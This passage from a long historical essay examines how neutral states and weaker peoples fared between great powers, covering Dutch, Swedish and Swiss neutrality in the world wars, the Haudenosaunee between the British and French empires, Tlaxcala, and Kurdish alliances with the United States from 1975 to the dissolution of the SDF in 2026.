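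With the original numbers, V + R − C is 15, so a neutral facing a single power is safe if it provides trade worth more than 15. If there are two powers and k is 0.8, it must provide each with trade worth more than 75. If k is 1, no amount is enough, because each power loses as much from its enemy's trade with the neutral as it gains from its own.

The Dutch came close to this trap in 1918. In March, the Allies seized Dutch merchant ships in Allied ports. Ludendorff, who was effectively running Germany's war, responded by demanding the right to send military transports across Dutch territory. The Dutch commander-in-chief thought war was near. But Germany had just begun a huge offensive in France and had few troops to spare, and its civilian leaders probably did not support Ludendorff's most extreme demand. The two countries agreed that Germany could send trains carrying sand, gravel, timber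 and oats, with Dutch officers checking the loads. Klinkert adds that the Allies considered Dutch neutrality a major interest but had hardly any troops to send if it failed.

Sweden negotiated first with whichever side seemed stronger, then took the result to the other. It dealt first with London in late 1939 and with Berlin after Norway fell. From September 1943 it increasingly gave in to the Allies, who threatened in 1944 to retaliate if it did not reduce its trade with Germany. Wylie records that by mid-1943 the Allies had also blacklisted more than a thousand companies in each of Portugal, Spain and Switzerland for dealing with the Axis.

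Neutrals could also try to lower k. Smuggling goods to Britain helped because Germany was less likely to punish exports it did not know about. Services that both sides wanted were better still. When Swiss diplomats visited British prisoners in Germany and German prisoners in Britain, both governments gained and neither had much reason to object. Dreyer and Jesse call this aspect of Swiss neutrality a collective good.

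The political scientist Efraim Karsh, whose work Bollt summarises, argues that appeasement works best where one power clearly dominates. Germany dominated Sweden's region after April 1940, whereas no power had clearly dominated Scandinavia just before. But appeasement also depends on the dominant power having a war to fight elsewhere. Sweden's ore was valuable because Germany was fighting Britain and then the Soviet Union. If Germany had won, it would have needed the ore less urgently and had far more troops available to take it.

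### Which explanation fits best

Golson's figures for the late 1930s and 1940 allow a rough check on whether armies kept invaders out.

| Country | Men under arms | Modern aircraft | German invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 600,000 | 50 | May 1940 |
| Switzerland | 435,000 | 200 | None |
| Sweden | 403,000 | 257 | None |
| Netherlands | 400,000 | None | May 1940 |
| Norway | 56,000 | 24 | April 1940 |
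| Denmark | 14,000 | None | April 1940 |

Belgium had the largest army of the six neutrals, but Germany invaded it anyway because going through Belgium avoided the Maginot Line, the French border fortifications. The Dutch and Swedish armies were about the same size, yet Germany invaded the Netherlands and not Sweden. The two survivors had many more modern aircraft than the other four, but Germany had over 2,500, and six countries are too few to prove much.

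Armed deterrence looks more convincing where the invader had an alternative, as Germany did in 1914 when it could go around the Netherlands. Switzerland may be another example. Germany planned to invade it in the summer of 1940, but some of the plans called for as many as 500,000 troops, and Germany could already buy Swiss machinery without invading. Dreyer and Jesse also credit the international recognition of Swiss neutrality since 1815. But a guarantee dating from 1839 did not save Belgium, so recognition can have helped Switzerland only slightly, if at all.

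There is good evidence that the survivors were useful, but less evidence that usefulness saved them. Golson infers that their concessions were worth more to Germany than conquest, partly because Germany did not invade. The thesis has no separate measure of what conquest was worth, and it studies only survivors in detail. Golson also cites work on bond prices by the economist Bruno Frey and colleagues, which provides some independent support. It shows that investors saw little risk of an invasion of Switzerland after June 1940, though they may have been reacting to Germany's other plans as much as to Swiss exports.

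Karsh puts more weight on skill, arguing that neutrals that understood their constraints and chose suitable tools stayed out, while less adept ones were dragged in. Sweden's diplomats do seem skilful, but it is easy to see skill in a government that survived. Sweden also made its most successful concessions after Norway's fall had removed much of the danger of a British landing. It is not clear that better diplomacy could have kept Norway out of the war in early April 1940.

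Location probably best explains which neutrals were attacked. Karsh himself calls it perhaps the main constraint on a state's survival. Stacy Bergstrom Haldi, whom Bollt also discusses, finds that warring states attack neutrals when they need the territory, or something in it, for their main fight. Belgium in 1914 and Norway in 1940 both fit this pattern. The sea helped protect Ireland and Turkey.

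For neutrals, where the war went next was largely a matter of luck. Dreyer and Jesse say that Germany's campaign against the Soviet Union played an enormous role in reducing the threat to Switzerland. The Swiss had no part in the decision to invade. Germany also planned to cross Spain in early 1941 to capture Gibraltar from the British, but shelved the operation in December 1940 when Franco would not agree to enter the war. By the summer of 1941, most of the German army was in Russia.

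Being useful to Germany and having a respectable army seem to have helped neutral countries, but much less if Germany needed to cross their territory or expected its enemy to seize it. Switzerland and Sweden were in neither position. Their usefulness and their armies gave Germany reasons to put off invading them, and it never invaded either.

### The lessons that small states drew

After each world war, governments had to decide whether neutrality had worked. Reiter (1994), in *Learning, Realism, and Alliances*, tested two explanations of small powers' choices in the twentieth century, one that they seek allies when threats are high and the other that they repeat whatever worked for them in the last world war and abandon whatever failed. Reiter counted an invasion as a failure of neutrality.

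A country's experience in the last world war predicted its choice between alliance and neutrality very well. The level of threat had only marginal effects, which may even have been opposite to the expected direction. Belgium, the Netherlands and Norway, which had been neutral and were invaded, joined NATO in 1949, while Sweden, Switzerland and Ireland, which had been neutral and were spared, did not. *Crucible of Beliefs* (Reiter 1996) develops the argument at book length.

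Belgium is a partial exception. It made a military agreement with France in 1920, as the theory predicts for a country that Germany had invaded. It then ended the alliance in 1936, mainly because of domestic politics, and was neutral again when Germany invaded in 1940.

If neutral states escaped a war largely through luck and location, it was risky for them to conclude that neutrality would protect them again. The Netherlands stayed out of the First World War partly because Germany wanted Dutch ports open. It remained neutral for the next twenty years, and Germany defeated it in five days in 1940. Sweden stayed out of military alliances for much longer. It applied to join NATO in May 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, which suggests that a large enough threat can lead a small state to give up neutrality even if it has not been attacked.

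## Native American nations between European empires

Sweden kept out of the Second World War partly by trading with both sides. In the eighteenth century the Haudenosaunee, also called the Iroquois, were more ambitious and made the English and French empires bid against each other for about sixty years. They were a confederacy of five nations (the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca, from east to west) in what is now upstate New York. The English were at Albany, just to their east, and the French were to the north, along the St Lawrence River. Both wanted furs from the Great Lakes, and the Haudenosaunee lived beside the best routes.

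### From one patron to none

The Five Nations had first tried relying on a single patron. In the late 1670s they formed an alliance with New York, the main one in a set of ties known as the Covenant Chain, and in the 1690s they fought New France alongside the English. The historian Daniel Richter, in *Cultural Brokers and Intercultural Politics*, calls the war an "almost unmitigated disaster" for the Five Nations, because the English gave them little help. French armies and their native allies destroyed Mohawk villages in 1693 and Onondaga and Oneida villages in 1696. By a colonial count, the confederacy had about 2,550 fighting men in 1689 and 1,230 in 1698. Part of this decline came from men moving to Catholic mission villages near Montreal.

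The Haudenosaunee made two agreements in the summer of 1701. At a peace conference in Montreal attended by more than thirty nations, they promised to stay neutral in any war between England and France. In return, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Great Peace of Montreal, 1701*, they could trade freely and buy French goods more cheaply. At Albany, they transferred a hunting territory to the English crown. It covered about 800 miles by 400, north and west of the lakes, and had become dangerous for them to use. *Iroquoia* (Cornell University Press, 2025) interprets this as a request for protection. The Haudenosaunee expected to keep hunting there while the English kept others from interfering. The English treated it as a transfer of ownership, and a New York official used Haudenosaunee conquests to claim much of the Great Lakes for Britain in a 1727 map.

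### Selling to both sides

British goods were usually cheaper and better than French ones, and the British navy could close the St Lawrence in wartime. So the Haudenosaunee encouraged western nations, including former enemies, to cross their territory to Albany, and the travellers paid for food, shelter and safe passage. The French offered the western nations gifts, gunsmiths and trading posts closer to their homes.

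In 1716 a New York agent asked the Seneca for permission to open a trading post on Lake Ontario, and found five French traders and a smith already working there. The Seneca agreed anyway. By the end of that summer, some Seneca men were promising the French exclusive trade if the terms were good enough, such as a gun for three elk skins.

The Onondaga gained even more from a single French blockhouse. In 1711 some of their leaders accepted a large French present of weapons and let the French build the blockhouse near their village. Peter Schuyler of Albany arrived with an armed party to complain. He gave a present of his own, and other Onondaga leaders let him pull the blockhouse down. The next year New York's governor proposed an English fort there, and the Onondaga refused. In a July 1712 speech, which the historian Robert Venables reproduces, Schuyler was told that trade had been the foundation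 of the alliance and that high prices might break it.

An invented example shows why both empires kept paying. Suppose a nation's help in war is worth 20 to Britain, its neutrality is worth 0, and its joining France would leave Britain worse off by 40. If the nation would otherwise join France, Britain should be willing to pay up to 40 to keep it neutral. The Allies had a similar reason to buy Spanish wolfram. How much Britain actually pays depends on whether it believes the nation might join France.

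The payments became very large in the Seven Years' War, which began in North America in 1754. William Johnson, who handled Britain's relations with the northern nations, spent nearly £20,000 on them between March 1755 and October 1756, whereas New York had set aside £170 for presents to the whole confederacy in 1755. Yet according to *Iroquoia*, only two Onondaga men helped to defend the British fort at Oswego when the French besieged it in August 1756. A British general had offered scouts up to ten shillings a day, and Johnson failed to persuade them to accept two. The Seneca, who had about 1,000 fighting men, mostly stayed at home. In December 1757 they asked Johnson for a smith and a trader, saying they had plenty of furs to sell because their young men had not been at war. Johnson doubted their loyalty, but the British commander told him to send both, though without guns to sell.

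Competition also made the empires more careful. New France put off building near the Seneca for years, partly because its governor expected their leaders to object. Forty-seven British traders complained in 1754 that Mohawk and Oneida men were boarding their boats with axes and taking rum, but New York's officials did not raise the matter with either nation.

The Haudenosaunee had more than forty years of relative peace after 1701, but their diplomacy was not the only reason. Britain and France were at peace with each other from 1713 to 1744, so for most of that time there was no war between them for the confederacy to join. The confederacy's population did recover. Johnson counted about 1,950 fighting men in 1763, including 140 Tuscarora, a nation that had fled war in North Carolina and joined the confederacy as its sixth member. Multiplying by four or five, a common rule of thumb, gives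 a population of very roughly 8,000 to 10,000, compared with 5,000 to 6,000 in 1698.

### Settlers kept coming

Playing two governments against each other did much less to hold back settlers. The Mohawk, who lived closest to Albany, broke their neutrality by joining two failed British expeditions against Canada, in 1709 and 1711. Fearing French revenge, they asked for a fort. The British built one in 1712, and colonists moved in under its protection. By 1715, 580 German settlers lived along one creek in Mohawk country, as many as the Mohawk in the whole valley. New York's colonial population grew from about 20,000 in 1700 to 65,000 in 1740 and 160,000 in 1770.

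The nations also competed with one another. Onondaga leaders told the British at Albany about Seneca dealings with the French and hoped the British would stop the French from building a fort at Niagara, but the British had too few soldiers. Once the French had a post at Niagara and the British had one at Oswego, western traders no longer needed Haudenosaunee hospitality on the way to Albany. Each post had benefited the people who allowed it, but together the posts took away much of the confederacy's business as a middleman.

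### Paris, 1763

The British captured Niagara and Quebec in 1759 and Montreal in 1760, and the Haudenosaunee soon lost their bargaining power. The British commander, Jeffery Amherst, wanted to restrict their supply of weapons and ammunition and expected them to go back to hunting for a living. In the invented example, Britain no longer risked losing 40 to France and, with the fighting over, had little use for help worth 20.

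In the Treaty of Paris of February 1763, France gave up Canada and its claims east of the Mississippi, except New Orleans. No native nation took part in the negotiations, although native people controlled most of the land being transferred.

Many of them did not accept the result. From May 1763, a coalition of nations around the Great Lakes and the Ohio River, including some of the Seneca, captured eight British forts in Pontiac's War. Some hoped to bring the French back. They failed, but Britain recalled Amherst and resumed giving presents. So native nations still had some leverage without a second empire. If a coalition fighting alone could inflict losses of 15 on Britain, Britain should have been willing to concede up to 15 to avoid them, which is much less than 40.

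Britain also drew a line along the Appalachian Mountains in October 1763 and forbade settlement west of it. Native leaders liked the idea but doubted it would work. *Iroquoia* quotes one who predicted that white people would "forget their agreements for the sake of our Lands". Britain did not send enough troops to enforce the line, and settlers and land speculators ignored it. With the French gone, Britain had less reason to spend money restraining its own colonists.

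The Haudenosaunee were victims of such deals but also made one at other nations' expense. In 1768 they sold Britain their claim to a huge area south of the Ohio River, where the Shawnee and Cherokee hunted. The sale directed settlers away from Haudenosaunee country and towards nations that had not agreed to it.

### Paris, 1783, and the gates of Fort Miami

The American Revolution created a new pair of rivals and split the Haudenosaunee confederacy. Most Mohawk and Seneca fighters joined the British, as did many Cayuga and Onondaga, while most Oneida and Tuscarora supported the Americans. In 1779 George Washington sent three expeditions into Haudenosaunee country with orders that it should "not be merely overrun, but destroyed". The troops burned dozens of towns and their orchards and stored corn, leaving the survivors to face a harsh winter.

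The 1783 treaty that ended the war drew the new border through the Great Lakes, which put most of Britain's native allies inside the United States. The treaty did not mention these allies. Britain had political reasons to be generous to the Americans, including the hope of drawing them away from France. Competition between strong powers, which had earlier brought the Haudenosaunee gifts, thus gave Britain a reason to sign away their land.

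Britain did give land on the Grand River, in present-day Ontario, to the Mohawk leader Joseph Brant and other Haudenosaunee who had lost their homes, and about 1,800 people settled there. The Oneida, who had sided with the Americans, fared little better than Britain's allies. New York bought nearly all their land over the following decades, often in violation of federal law, and by 1920 they had 32 acres left in the state.

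Britain kept several forts on the American side of the border and continued to supply the nations that were resisting settlement north of the Ohio. These nations had formed a confederacy, which destroyed an American army in 1791. In February 1794 the governor of British North America told a native delegation that Britain might be at war with the United States within a year. That spring British troops built Fort Miami, near present-day Toledo, to block an American advance on Detroit.

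On 20 August 1794, about 3,000 American troops under Anthony Wayne defeated some 1,300 warriors and a few Canadian militiamen at Fallen Timbers, near the fort. The warriors fell back to the fort, but its commander, Major William Campbell, kept the gates shut because letting them in might have started a war with the United States. Wayne then tried to provoke the garrison into firing, but Campbell refused.

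The battle killed 33 Americans and perhaps 25 to 40 of their opponents, and most of the warriors could have fought again. But they now knew that Britain would not fight beside them. In November Britain agreed to hand over its forts, and in August 1795 the defeated nations gave up most of what is now Ohio. Britain had kept its commitment vague in the way Snyder describes, encouraging its clients enough to keep them fighting but never promising to join them.

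### Ghent, 1814

Britain needed native allies again when the United States declared war in 1812. Many of these allies followed the Shawnee leader Tecumseh, who wanted the nations to hold their remaining land in common. British officers recruited some of them by promising an independent native state.

At first the British kept this promise. When peace talks opened at Ghent, in present-day Belgium, in August 1814, they demanded that the United States give up 250,000 square miles for such a state. According to Oxford University Press's *What did the Treaty of Ghent do?*, this was more than 15% of American territory and included all or part of eight present-day states. The British were in a strong position because they had won the war at sea, the American government was nearly bankrupt, and Napoleon's defeat had freed experienced troops to cross the Atlantic.

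The buffer state would have protected Canada as well as the people living in it. Britain therefore had a selfish reason to persist, which makes the demand weaker evidence of loyalty to an ally. Even so, Britain dropped the idea within months, because the American negotiators would not give way and the British did not want to pay for a long war fought only against the United States. According to the National Park Service, American victories on Lake Champlain and at Baltimore in September also strengthened the American position. Tecumseh had died in battle the year before, and no native nation had a seat at the talks.

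The allies got Article IX instead. As given in Infoplease's *Treaty of Ghent*, it required the United States to end its wars with native nations and restore the "possessions, rights, and privileges" they had in 1811, as long as they stopped fighting too. It named no nations, drew no boundaries and assigned no one to check compliance. The United States made peace with many of the nations over the next few years, but it largely ignored the promise to restore what they had lost, and Britain showed little interest in enforcing it.

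In August 1814 General Andrew Jackson made the Creeks sign away more than 20 million acres in present-day Alabama and Georgia. Edward Nicolls, a British officer who had armed some of the Creeks, argued that Article IX required the Americans to return the land. In March 1815 he signed a treaty with Creek leaders that promised British protection. The British government never ratified it, and the Americans kept the land.

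Unlike the powers that partitioned Poland, Britain and the United States gained no territory in the Treaty of Ghent. The native nations east of the Mississippi still lost, because the settlement left the United States free to deal with them alone. Britain and the United States never fought each other again, so these nations had no second power to turn to.

### How weak were they?

Since Richard White published *The Middle Ground* in 1991, historians have moved well away from describing native nations as small peoples kept alive by the quarrels of large empires. White studied the Great Lakes region from 1650 to 1815 and argued that for much of that time neither the French nor the native nations could give the other orders. They needed each other for trade and war, so they developed shared customs for settling killings, exchanging gifts and making alliances. The French governor was called "father",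 which to native allies meant someone who gave presents and settled quarrels but had no right to command.

Kathleen DuVal's *The Native Ground* (2006) describes the Arkansas valley as a place where native nations set the terms and Europeans had to adapt. Pekka Hämäläinen's *The Comanche Empire* (2008) argues that the Comanche dominated the southern plains well into the nineteenth century, raiding Spanish and then Mexican settlements and collecting tribute from some. The Canadian Museum of History describes Indigenous powers as still dominating regional affairs in the Northeast in 1701.

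Many native nations were at first too powerful to count as bystanders. The French and British gave them gifts partly because these nations were dangerous. Rivalry made their friendship more valuable to each empire, but a nation that could not have hurt either one would have had little to bargain with. Native nations fought Pontiac's War and won their victory of 1791 without a second empire openly fighting, although British supplies helped them in 1791.

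The other change is to the idea that the Haudenosaunee had a single policy. Richter describes the confederacy as a cluster of autonomous villages, whose leaders relied on personal ties and often pursued conflicting aims. Some favoured the French, others the English, and others wanted to keep both at a distance. The balance between the empires was therefore partly a strategy and partly the result of unresolved disagreement. This disagreement may have made the threat to change sides more convincing, since in any year some villages really were leaning towards France.

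White's history still ends in 1815, with the Great Lakes nations unable to make Americans compromise. The rival empire had gone, and settlers had become too numerous for a native coalition to threaten to drive them back. These two causes are hard to separate. A lasting French presence would probably have slowed the losses, but it is hard to see how it could have stopped them once New York alone had 160,000 colonists.

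### Tlaxcala

The people of Tlaxcala, in central Mexico, backed the winning side and were rewarded for it. In 1519 their state was independent but surrounded by the Aztec Empire, which had fought it for decades. The Tlaxcalans first fought Hernán Cortés, then became his most important allies. About a thousand Spaniards took part in the siege of the Aztec capital in 1521, alongside between 50,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Tlaxcalans and their neighbours did most of the fighting.

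They kept important privileges for generations after the empire that had made them useful was gone, although, judging by the Haudenosaunee case, they should have lost their leverage. Their own nobles governed the province under Spanish supervision, and the crown did not hand its people over to individual conquerors as forced labour, though it did so in much of Mexico. A royal decree of 1535 gave their capital the title of city. But they had to send the crown maize every year, despite claiming to be exempt from tribute.

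Tlaxcala stayed useful to Spain after 1521, which probably explains much of this. Its soldiers joined later conquests, and in 1591 its families founded six colonies on the northern frontier, where Spain had few settlers and many enemies. Tlaxcalan nobles also sent delegations to Spain to remind the king of what they had done. The crown had reason to listen because it did not want the conquerors to grow too powerful. This gave the Tlaxcalans a rivalry to exploit between the king and the colonists, though a milder one than they had lost.

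None of this protected the Tlaxcalans from disease. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520 and killed Maxixcatzin, one of the rulers who had made the alliance, before the Aztec capital fell. Two more great epidemics followed, in the 1540s and 1570s. Tlaxcala's population in 1519 is often given as 300,000, but nobody took a census, and estimates for all of central Mexico range from about 5 million to 25 million. By the early seventeenth century, roughly 1 million native people remained in central Mexico, which implies a loss of 80% to 96%. Tlaxcala lost most of its people too.

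The Haudenosaunee had also suffered from disease long before they began to balance the two empires. The archaeologist Dean Snow estimates that smallpox reduced the Mohawk from about 7,700 people to 2,800 in the 1630s, when they were on good terms with their Dutch trading partners. Even friendly Europeans could bring the disease, and no treaty with them could have kept it out.

Tlaxcala kept its privileges even after its population declined. San Esteban, the northernmost of the colonies founded in 1591, remained a separate Tlaxcalan town beside the Spanish settlement of Saltillo until 1834, thirteen years after Spanish rule in Mexico ended.

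## Armed clients of great powers: the Kurds and the harkis

Spain still needed Tlaxcalan soldiers long after the Aztec capital fell, but many patrons arm a people for one war and lose interest when it ends. This has happened to the Kurds several times. The Kurds number at least 30 million and have no state. Most live in and around the mountains where Turkey, Iran, Iraq and Syria meet. All four governments have used force against their own Kurds, and at times they have also helped Kurds in a neighbouring country. An outside power that wants to weaken one of the four can usually find Kurdish fighters who need weapons.

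### Iraq, 1972 to 1975

In March 1970 the Iraqi government promised self-rule within four years to Mustafa Barzani, who had led a Kurdish revolt since 1961. The two sides could not agree on who would control the oil city of Kirkuk. In 1972 Iraq signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union, and the Shah of Iran asked President Nixon to help him arm the Kurds. Nixon agreed. The CIA spent about $16 million in all, much less than Iran did, but Barzani valued the American role mainly as a guarantee that the Shah, whom he did not trust, would not drop him.

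The Pike Committee, which investigated the intelligence agencies for the US House of Representatives, concluded in a report leaked in 1976 that neither Nixon nor the Shah wanted the Kurds to win. They wanted the fighting to continue at a level that would drain Iraq's resources, and nobody told the Kurds this.

The aid made the Kurds' position worse in two ways. Iraq offered limited self-rule in March 1974, and Barzani, who expected more help from abroad, turned it down. The committee thought the Kurds might have reached a settlement without foreign encouragement. Barzani's men had also fought as guerrillas, giving up ground when they had to. With Iranian artillery support, they began to hold fixed lines against the Iraqi army, which they could not do without Iran.

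On 6 March 1975 the Shah and Saddam Hussein, then Iraq's vice-president, made a deal at an oil summit in Algiers. Iraq accepted the border Iran had long wanted, along the deepest channel of the Shatt al-Arab river, and Iran agreed to stop helping the Kurds. Iranian gunners went home within days, and the Iraqi army attacked. Barzani appealed to Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, and got no answer. He gave up the war before the end of the month.

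The committee counted over 200,000 Kurdish refugees in Iran and found that Iran later forced more than 40,000 of them back. A senior official told the committee that "covert action should not be confused with missionary work".

Some historians think the Americans deserve less blame. Bryan Gibson argues in *Sold Out?* (2015) that the Shah made his decision without consulting Washington, and Kissinger wrote that saving the Kurds would have meant opening a new front in hostile mountains just as South Vietnam was collapsing. The United States had no border with Iraqi Kurdistan, so it could hardly have supplied the Kurds once Iran refused. But this also means the American guarantee was worth very little from the start, and American officials were much better placed than Barzani to know that.

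### Reprisals for working with Iran

By 1978 Iraq had destroyed about 1,400 villages near its borders and moved some 600,000 people into settlements the army could watch. Saddam broke the Algiers deal in September 1980 by invading Iran, and the main Iraqi Kurdish parties soon accepted Iranian help again.

In 1983 Barzani's sons helped Iranian troops capture the border town of Haj Omran. Iraqi soldiers then took between 5,000 and 8,000 men and boys from the settlements where members of the Barzani tribe had lived since 1975, and killed them. The victims had been under Iraqi guard for years and could not have fought for Iran. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft dropped chemical weapons on Halabja, a Kurdish town that Iranian troops and Kurdish fighters had just captured, and killed up to 5,000 people. Human Rights Watch estimates that that year's wider Anfal campaign killed between 50,000 and 100,000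 Kurds. Kurdish officials usually put the number at 182,000.

Iraq's war with Iran only partly explains the Anfal. The government began moving Kurds out of oil areas and settling Arabs there before the war started in 1980, and the killing continued after the August 1988 ceasefire, when the Kurds were no longer useful to an enemy. But the ceasefire freed Iraqi troops for the last stage of the campaign, and Iran, exhausted by the war, did nothing to stop them.

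### The uprising of 1991

On 15 February 1991, during the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush called on the Iraqi people to force Saddam Hussein aside. Shia Arabs in the south rose up at the beginning of March, and the Kurds in the north a few days later. The Kurds held Kirkuk by 21 March. The United States had already agreed to a ceasefire that let Iraq fly helicopters, and it did not help either uprising. The Iraqi army crushed the southern uprising, retook Kirkuk at the end of March and advanced into the mountains.

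Kurds fled because they remembered 1988. More than a million went to Iran, and about 450,000 reached the Turkish border, where Turkey stopped most of them on freezing mountainsides. Relief workers thought hundreds were dying each day.

Until then events had gone much as they did in 1975, but the United States now changed course. It began dropping food from aircraft on 7 April and warned Iraq not to fly north of the 36th parallel. On 16 April Bush announced that troops would enter northern Iraq. Some 20,000 soldiers from the United States, Britain, France and other countries pushed the Iraqi army out of an area along the border, and most of the refugees had gone home by June. The soldiers left in July, but American and British aircraft based in Turkey patrolled the no-fly zone until 2003.

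The situation had changed since 1975. The refugees were on the border of Turkey, a NATO ally that had just helped in the war against Iraq. Turkey was fighting its own Kurdish insurgency and did not want half a million more Kurds. The refugees would not go home without protection there, so protecting them also solved Turkey's problem. President Özal of Turkey was among the first to propose a safe area, and British Prime Minister John Major took up the idea.

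Publicity mattered too. Television crews could reach the Turkish side of the mountains, and viewers had heard Bush call for an uprising a few weeks earlier. In 1975 the operation had been secret, so few voters knew that the United States had been backing the Kurds.

The third difference was that protecting the Kurds had become easier and less risky. The Americans already had aircraft and bases nearby, and Iraq never shot down a piloted aircraft in twelve years of patrols over the north and south. Iraq was also weak, having just lost a large part of its army in Kuwait, and it withdrew from the border area without a serious fight. In 1975, by contrast, it had Soviet weapons and a new agreement with Iran.

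Because these four conditions occurred together, it is hard to say how much each contributed, but two comparisons from the same spring help. Iran took in more than twice as many Kurds as had reached Turkey and got much less foreign help, so the number of refugees cannot have been decisive. The Shia rebels in the south had answered the same call from Bush and fought the same weakened army, with American troops only a few miles from some of them, but they got no safe area. The refugees there did not threaten a NATO ally, and American officials worried that a Shia victory would benefit Iran.

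The United States added a southern no-fly zone in August 1992, but the Iraqi army still controlled the ground and kept draining the marshes where rebels hid. So aircraft alone did not protect people. In the north, Kurdish fighters held the ground. They had taken Sulaymaniyah, which lies south of the 36th parallel, outside the northern no-fly zone. Saddam pulled his forces and officials out of most of the Kurdish region in October 1991, and the Kurds elected a parliament in May 1992.

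### How long self-rule lasted

The Kurds nearly lost their autonomy through their own divisions. The two main parties began fighting each other in 1994, and in August 1996 one of them, led by Barzani's son Masoud, invited Saddam's army to help it take Erbil, the regional capital. Iraqi tanks entered the city even though it lay inside the no-fly zone. The United States fired missiles at air defences in southern Iraq, which did not help Erbil, though the tanks soon withdrew.

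The region survived this and became a valuable ally when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. The Iraqi constitution of 2005 recognised its self-rule. In September 2017 the region held a vote on independence against American advice, and over 90% of voters chose to leave Iraq. The Iraqi army took Kirkuk three weeks later, and the Americans, who were friendly with both sides, did not intervene. The Kurds lost much of the disputed land they had held but kept their parliament and their own forces.

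The last American troops left Erbil on 30 September 2026, during a war between the United States and Iran. The Kurdish region is still semi-autonomous, 35 years after the uprising. But its ministry for the armed forces counted more than 1,000 drone and missile attacks during the conflict and called the loss of American air defences "a matter of concern", according to Naharnet's *US formally concludes mission in Iraq* (2026). Cheap air power protected the Kurds in 1991, when their enemy had few ways to strike from a distance, but Iran and its allies now have many.

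### Syria and the war against Islamic State

In late 2014 the jihadist group Islamic State was about to capture Kobani, a Kurdish town on Syria's border with Turkey. American air strikes helped a Kurdish militia, the People's Protection Units (YPG), hold it. The next year the YPG became the core of a larger force with Arab members, the Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF). The SDF was formed at Washington's instigation, according to The Levant Files' *Kurdish-Led SDF Formally Dissolves, Merges Into Syrian Army* (2026). It took Islamic State's last Syrian territory in March 2019 and by its own count lost about 11,000 fighters in the war. The United States provided training and more than $1 billion, according to Margolin and Tabler in The Washington Institute's *After the SDF*.

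American officials were fairly open about the limits of this relationship. In 2017 one of them, Jonathan Cohen, called it "temporary, transactional, and tactical". The relationship also made Turkey more hostile. Turkey would have opposed the YPG anyway, because it regards the group as a branch of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), the insurgents it had fought since 1984. But in January 2018 the American-led coalition announced that it would train a border force of 30,000 built around the SDF, and within a week Turkey attacked Afrin, a Kurdish district in north-west Syria. The United States had no troops in Afrin and did not defend it, so the Kurds there suffered from Turkey's hostility to the alliance without being protected by it.

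In August 2019 the United States persuaded the SDF to remove fortifications and heavy weapons from part of the Turkish border, to reassure Turkey. On 6 October the White House announced that American troops would move out of the way of a Turkish operation. Turkey attacked three days later. About 180,000 people fled, and Turkey and its Syrian allies took a strip of land about 120 kilometres long, including the town of Ras al-Ain.

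The SDF still had an army and other powers it could turn to. Within four days it had invited in troops from the Syrian government and its ally Russia, neither of which wanted Turkey to take more land. Several hundred American troops also stayed, after President Trump decided to guard the oilfields in the east. The SDF kept most of its territory for six more years. Here, a rivalry between strong powers did protect a weak party that one of them had deserted.

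### The offensive of January 2026

That rivalry ended in December 2024, when rebels led by Ahmed al-Sharaa overthrew the Syrian dictator Bashar al-Assad. Russia had backed Assad and could no longer offer the Kurds much. Turkey was on good terms with the new government, and the United States soon was too. In March 2025 al-Sharaa and the SDF's commander, Mazloum Abdi, agreed in principle to merge the SDF into the state, but they spent the rest of the year arguing about how to do it.

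Al-Sharaa's army attacked the SDF in January 2026. The SDF had held about a quarter of Syria, including large, mostly Arab areas that it had come to govern because the Americans wanted Islamic State driven out of them. Arab tribesmen there turned against the SDF, and it lost most of this land within days.

The Kurds pleaded for American intervention. On 20 January the US envoy, Tom Barrack, replied that the SDF's original purpose had "largely expired" because the government in Damascus was now willing and able to take over security, including the prisons that held Islamic State members (AFP, *US envoy says purpose of anti-IS alliance with Kurds 'largely expired'*, 2026). Guarding those prisoners had been the SDF's main remaining service to Washington. Syria's government had joined the coalition against Islamic State two months earlier and was offering to guard them and to control the whole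 country.

At the end of the month, Abdi and al-Sharaa signed a new agreement with American and French mediation. Former SDF fighters would join the army in their own brigades rather than individually. Al-Sharaa had also issued a decree that made Kurdish a national language, allowed schools to teach it, and made Nowruz, the spring new year, a national holiday. According to The Levant Files, the decree also restored citizenship to tens of thousands of Kurds whose families had lost it in a 1962 census. On 25 August, a day after the United States took Syria off its list of state sponsors of terrorism, Abdi announced that the SDF no longer existed. The Kurdish-led civil administration dissolved too. *From agreement to dissolution* (Alalouni, 2026), a timeline from Syria's state news agency, dates the announcement to 17 months after the first agreement.

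### Abandoned, or given a place in the new state?

Many Kurds see this as a betrayal. Glynn (2026), in *The end of the SDF*, grants that the SDF made errors of judgement but argues that other outcomes became impossible once the United States and its allies had chosen al-Sharaa. Glynn also thinks that an agreement between Israel and Syria in Paris that January cleared the way for the attack by leaving Turkey free to dominate most of the country. If so, outside powers abandoned the Kurds as part of a deal. The timing fits this account but is weak evidence of what the parties intended.

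On the more hopeful reading, the Kurds exchanged an army they could not have kept for rights no earlier Syrian government had given them. Ibrahim Hamidi, a Syrian journalist cited in Al-Monitor's *Neither victory nor defeat* (2026), argues that the push for Kurdish rights continues and that Abdi can advance it from inside the government. Eva Sheikh Mousa, a Kurdish woman from the town of Amuda, told the Associated Press that the SDF mattered less than the rights: "It's not that SDF is gone and so the Kurds are gone too." For *Kurds weigh hope and caution as Syria's SDF dissolves*, Al Abdo (2026) also spoke to a man from Afrin who accepted joining the army but found the end of the SDF hard after so many deaths.

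Both readings are partly right. The SDF asked for military help when it was losing and did not get it, which is abandonment even though no treaty required the United States to fight. The United States then helped negotiate terms much better than complete defeat. Syrian minorities had reason to fear worse, because in March 2025 fighters aligned with the new government had killed some 1,400 people on the coast, most of them Alawites, Assad's religious minority.

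The Kurds still had tens of thousands of armed men in the places where most Kurds live, so an assault there would have been bloody. Al-Sharaa also wanted American sanctions and terrorism listings lifted, and a massacre would have put that at risk. It is hard to tell how much each reason contributed to his restraint. The SDF might have got better terms by settling in 2025, when it still held a quarter of the country, as Barzani might have in 1974.

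### What has happened since August

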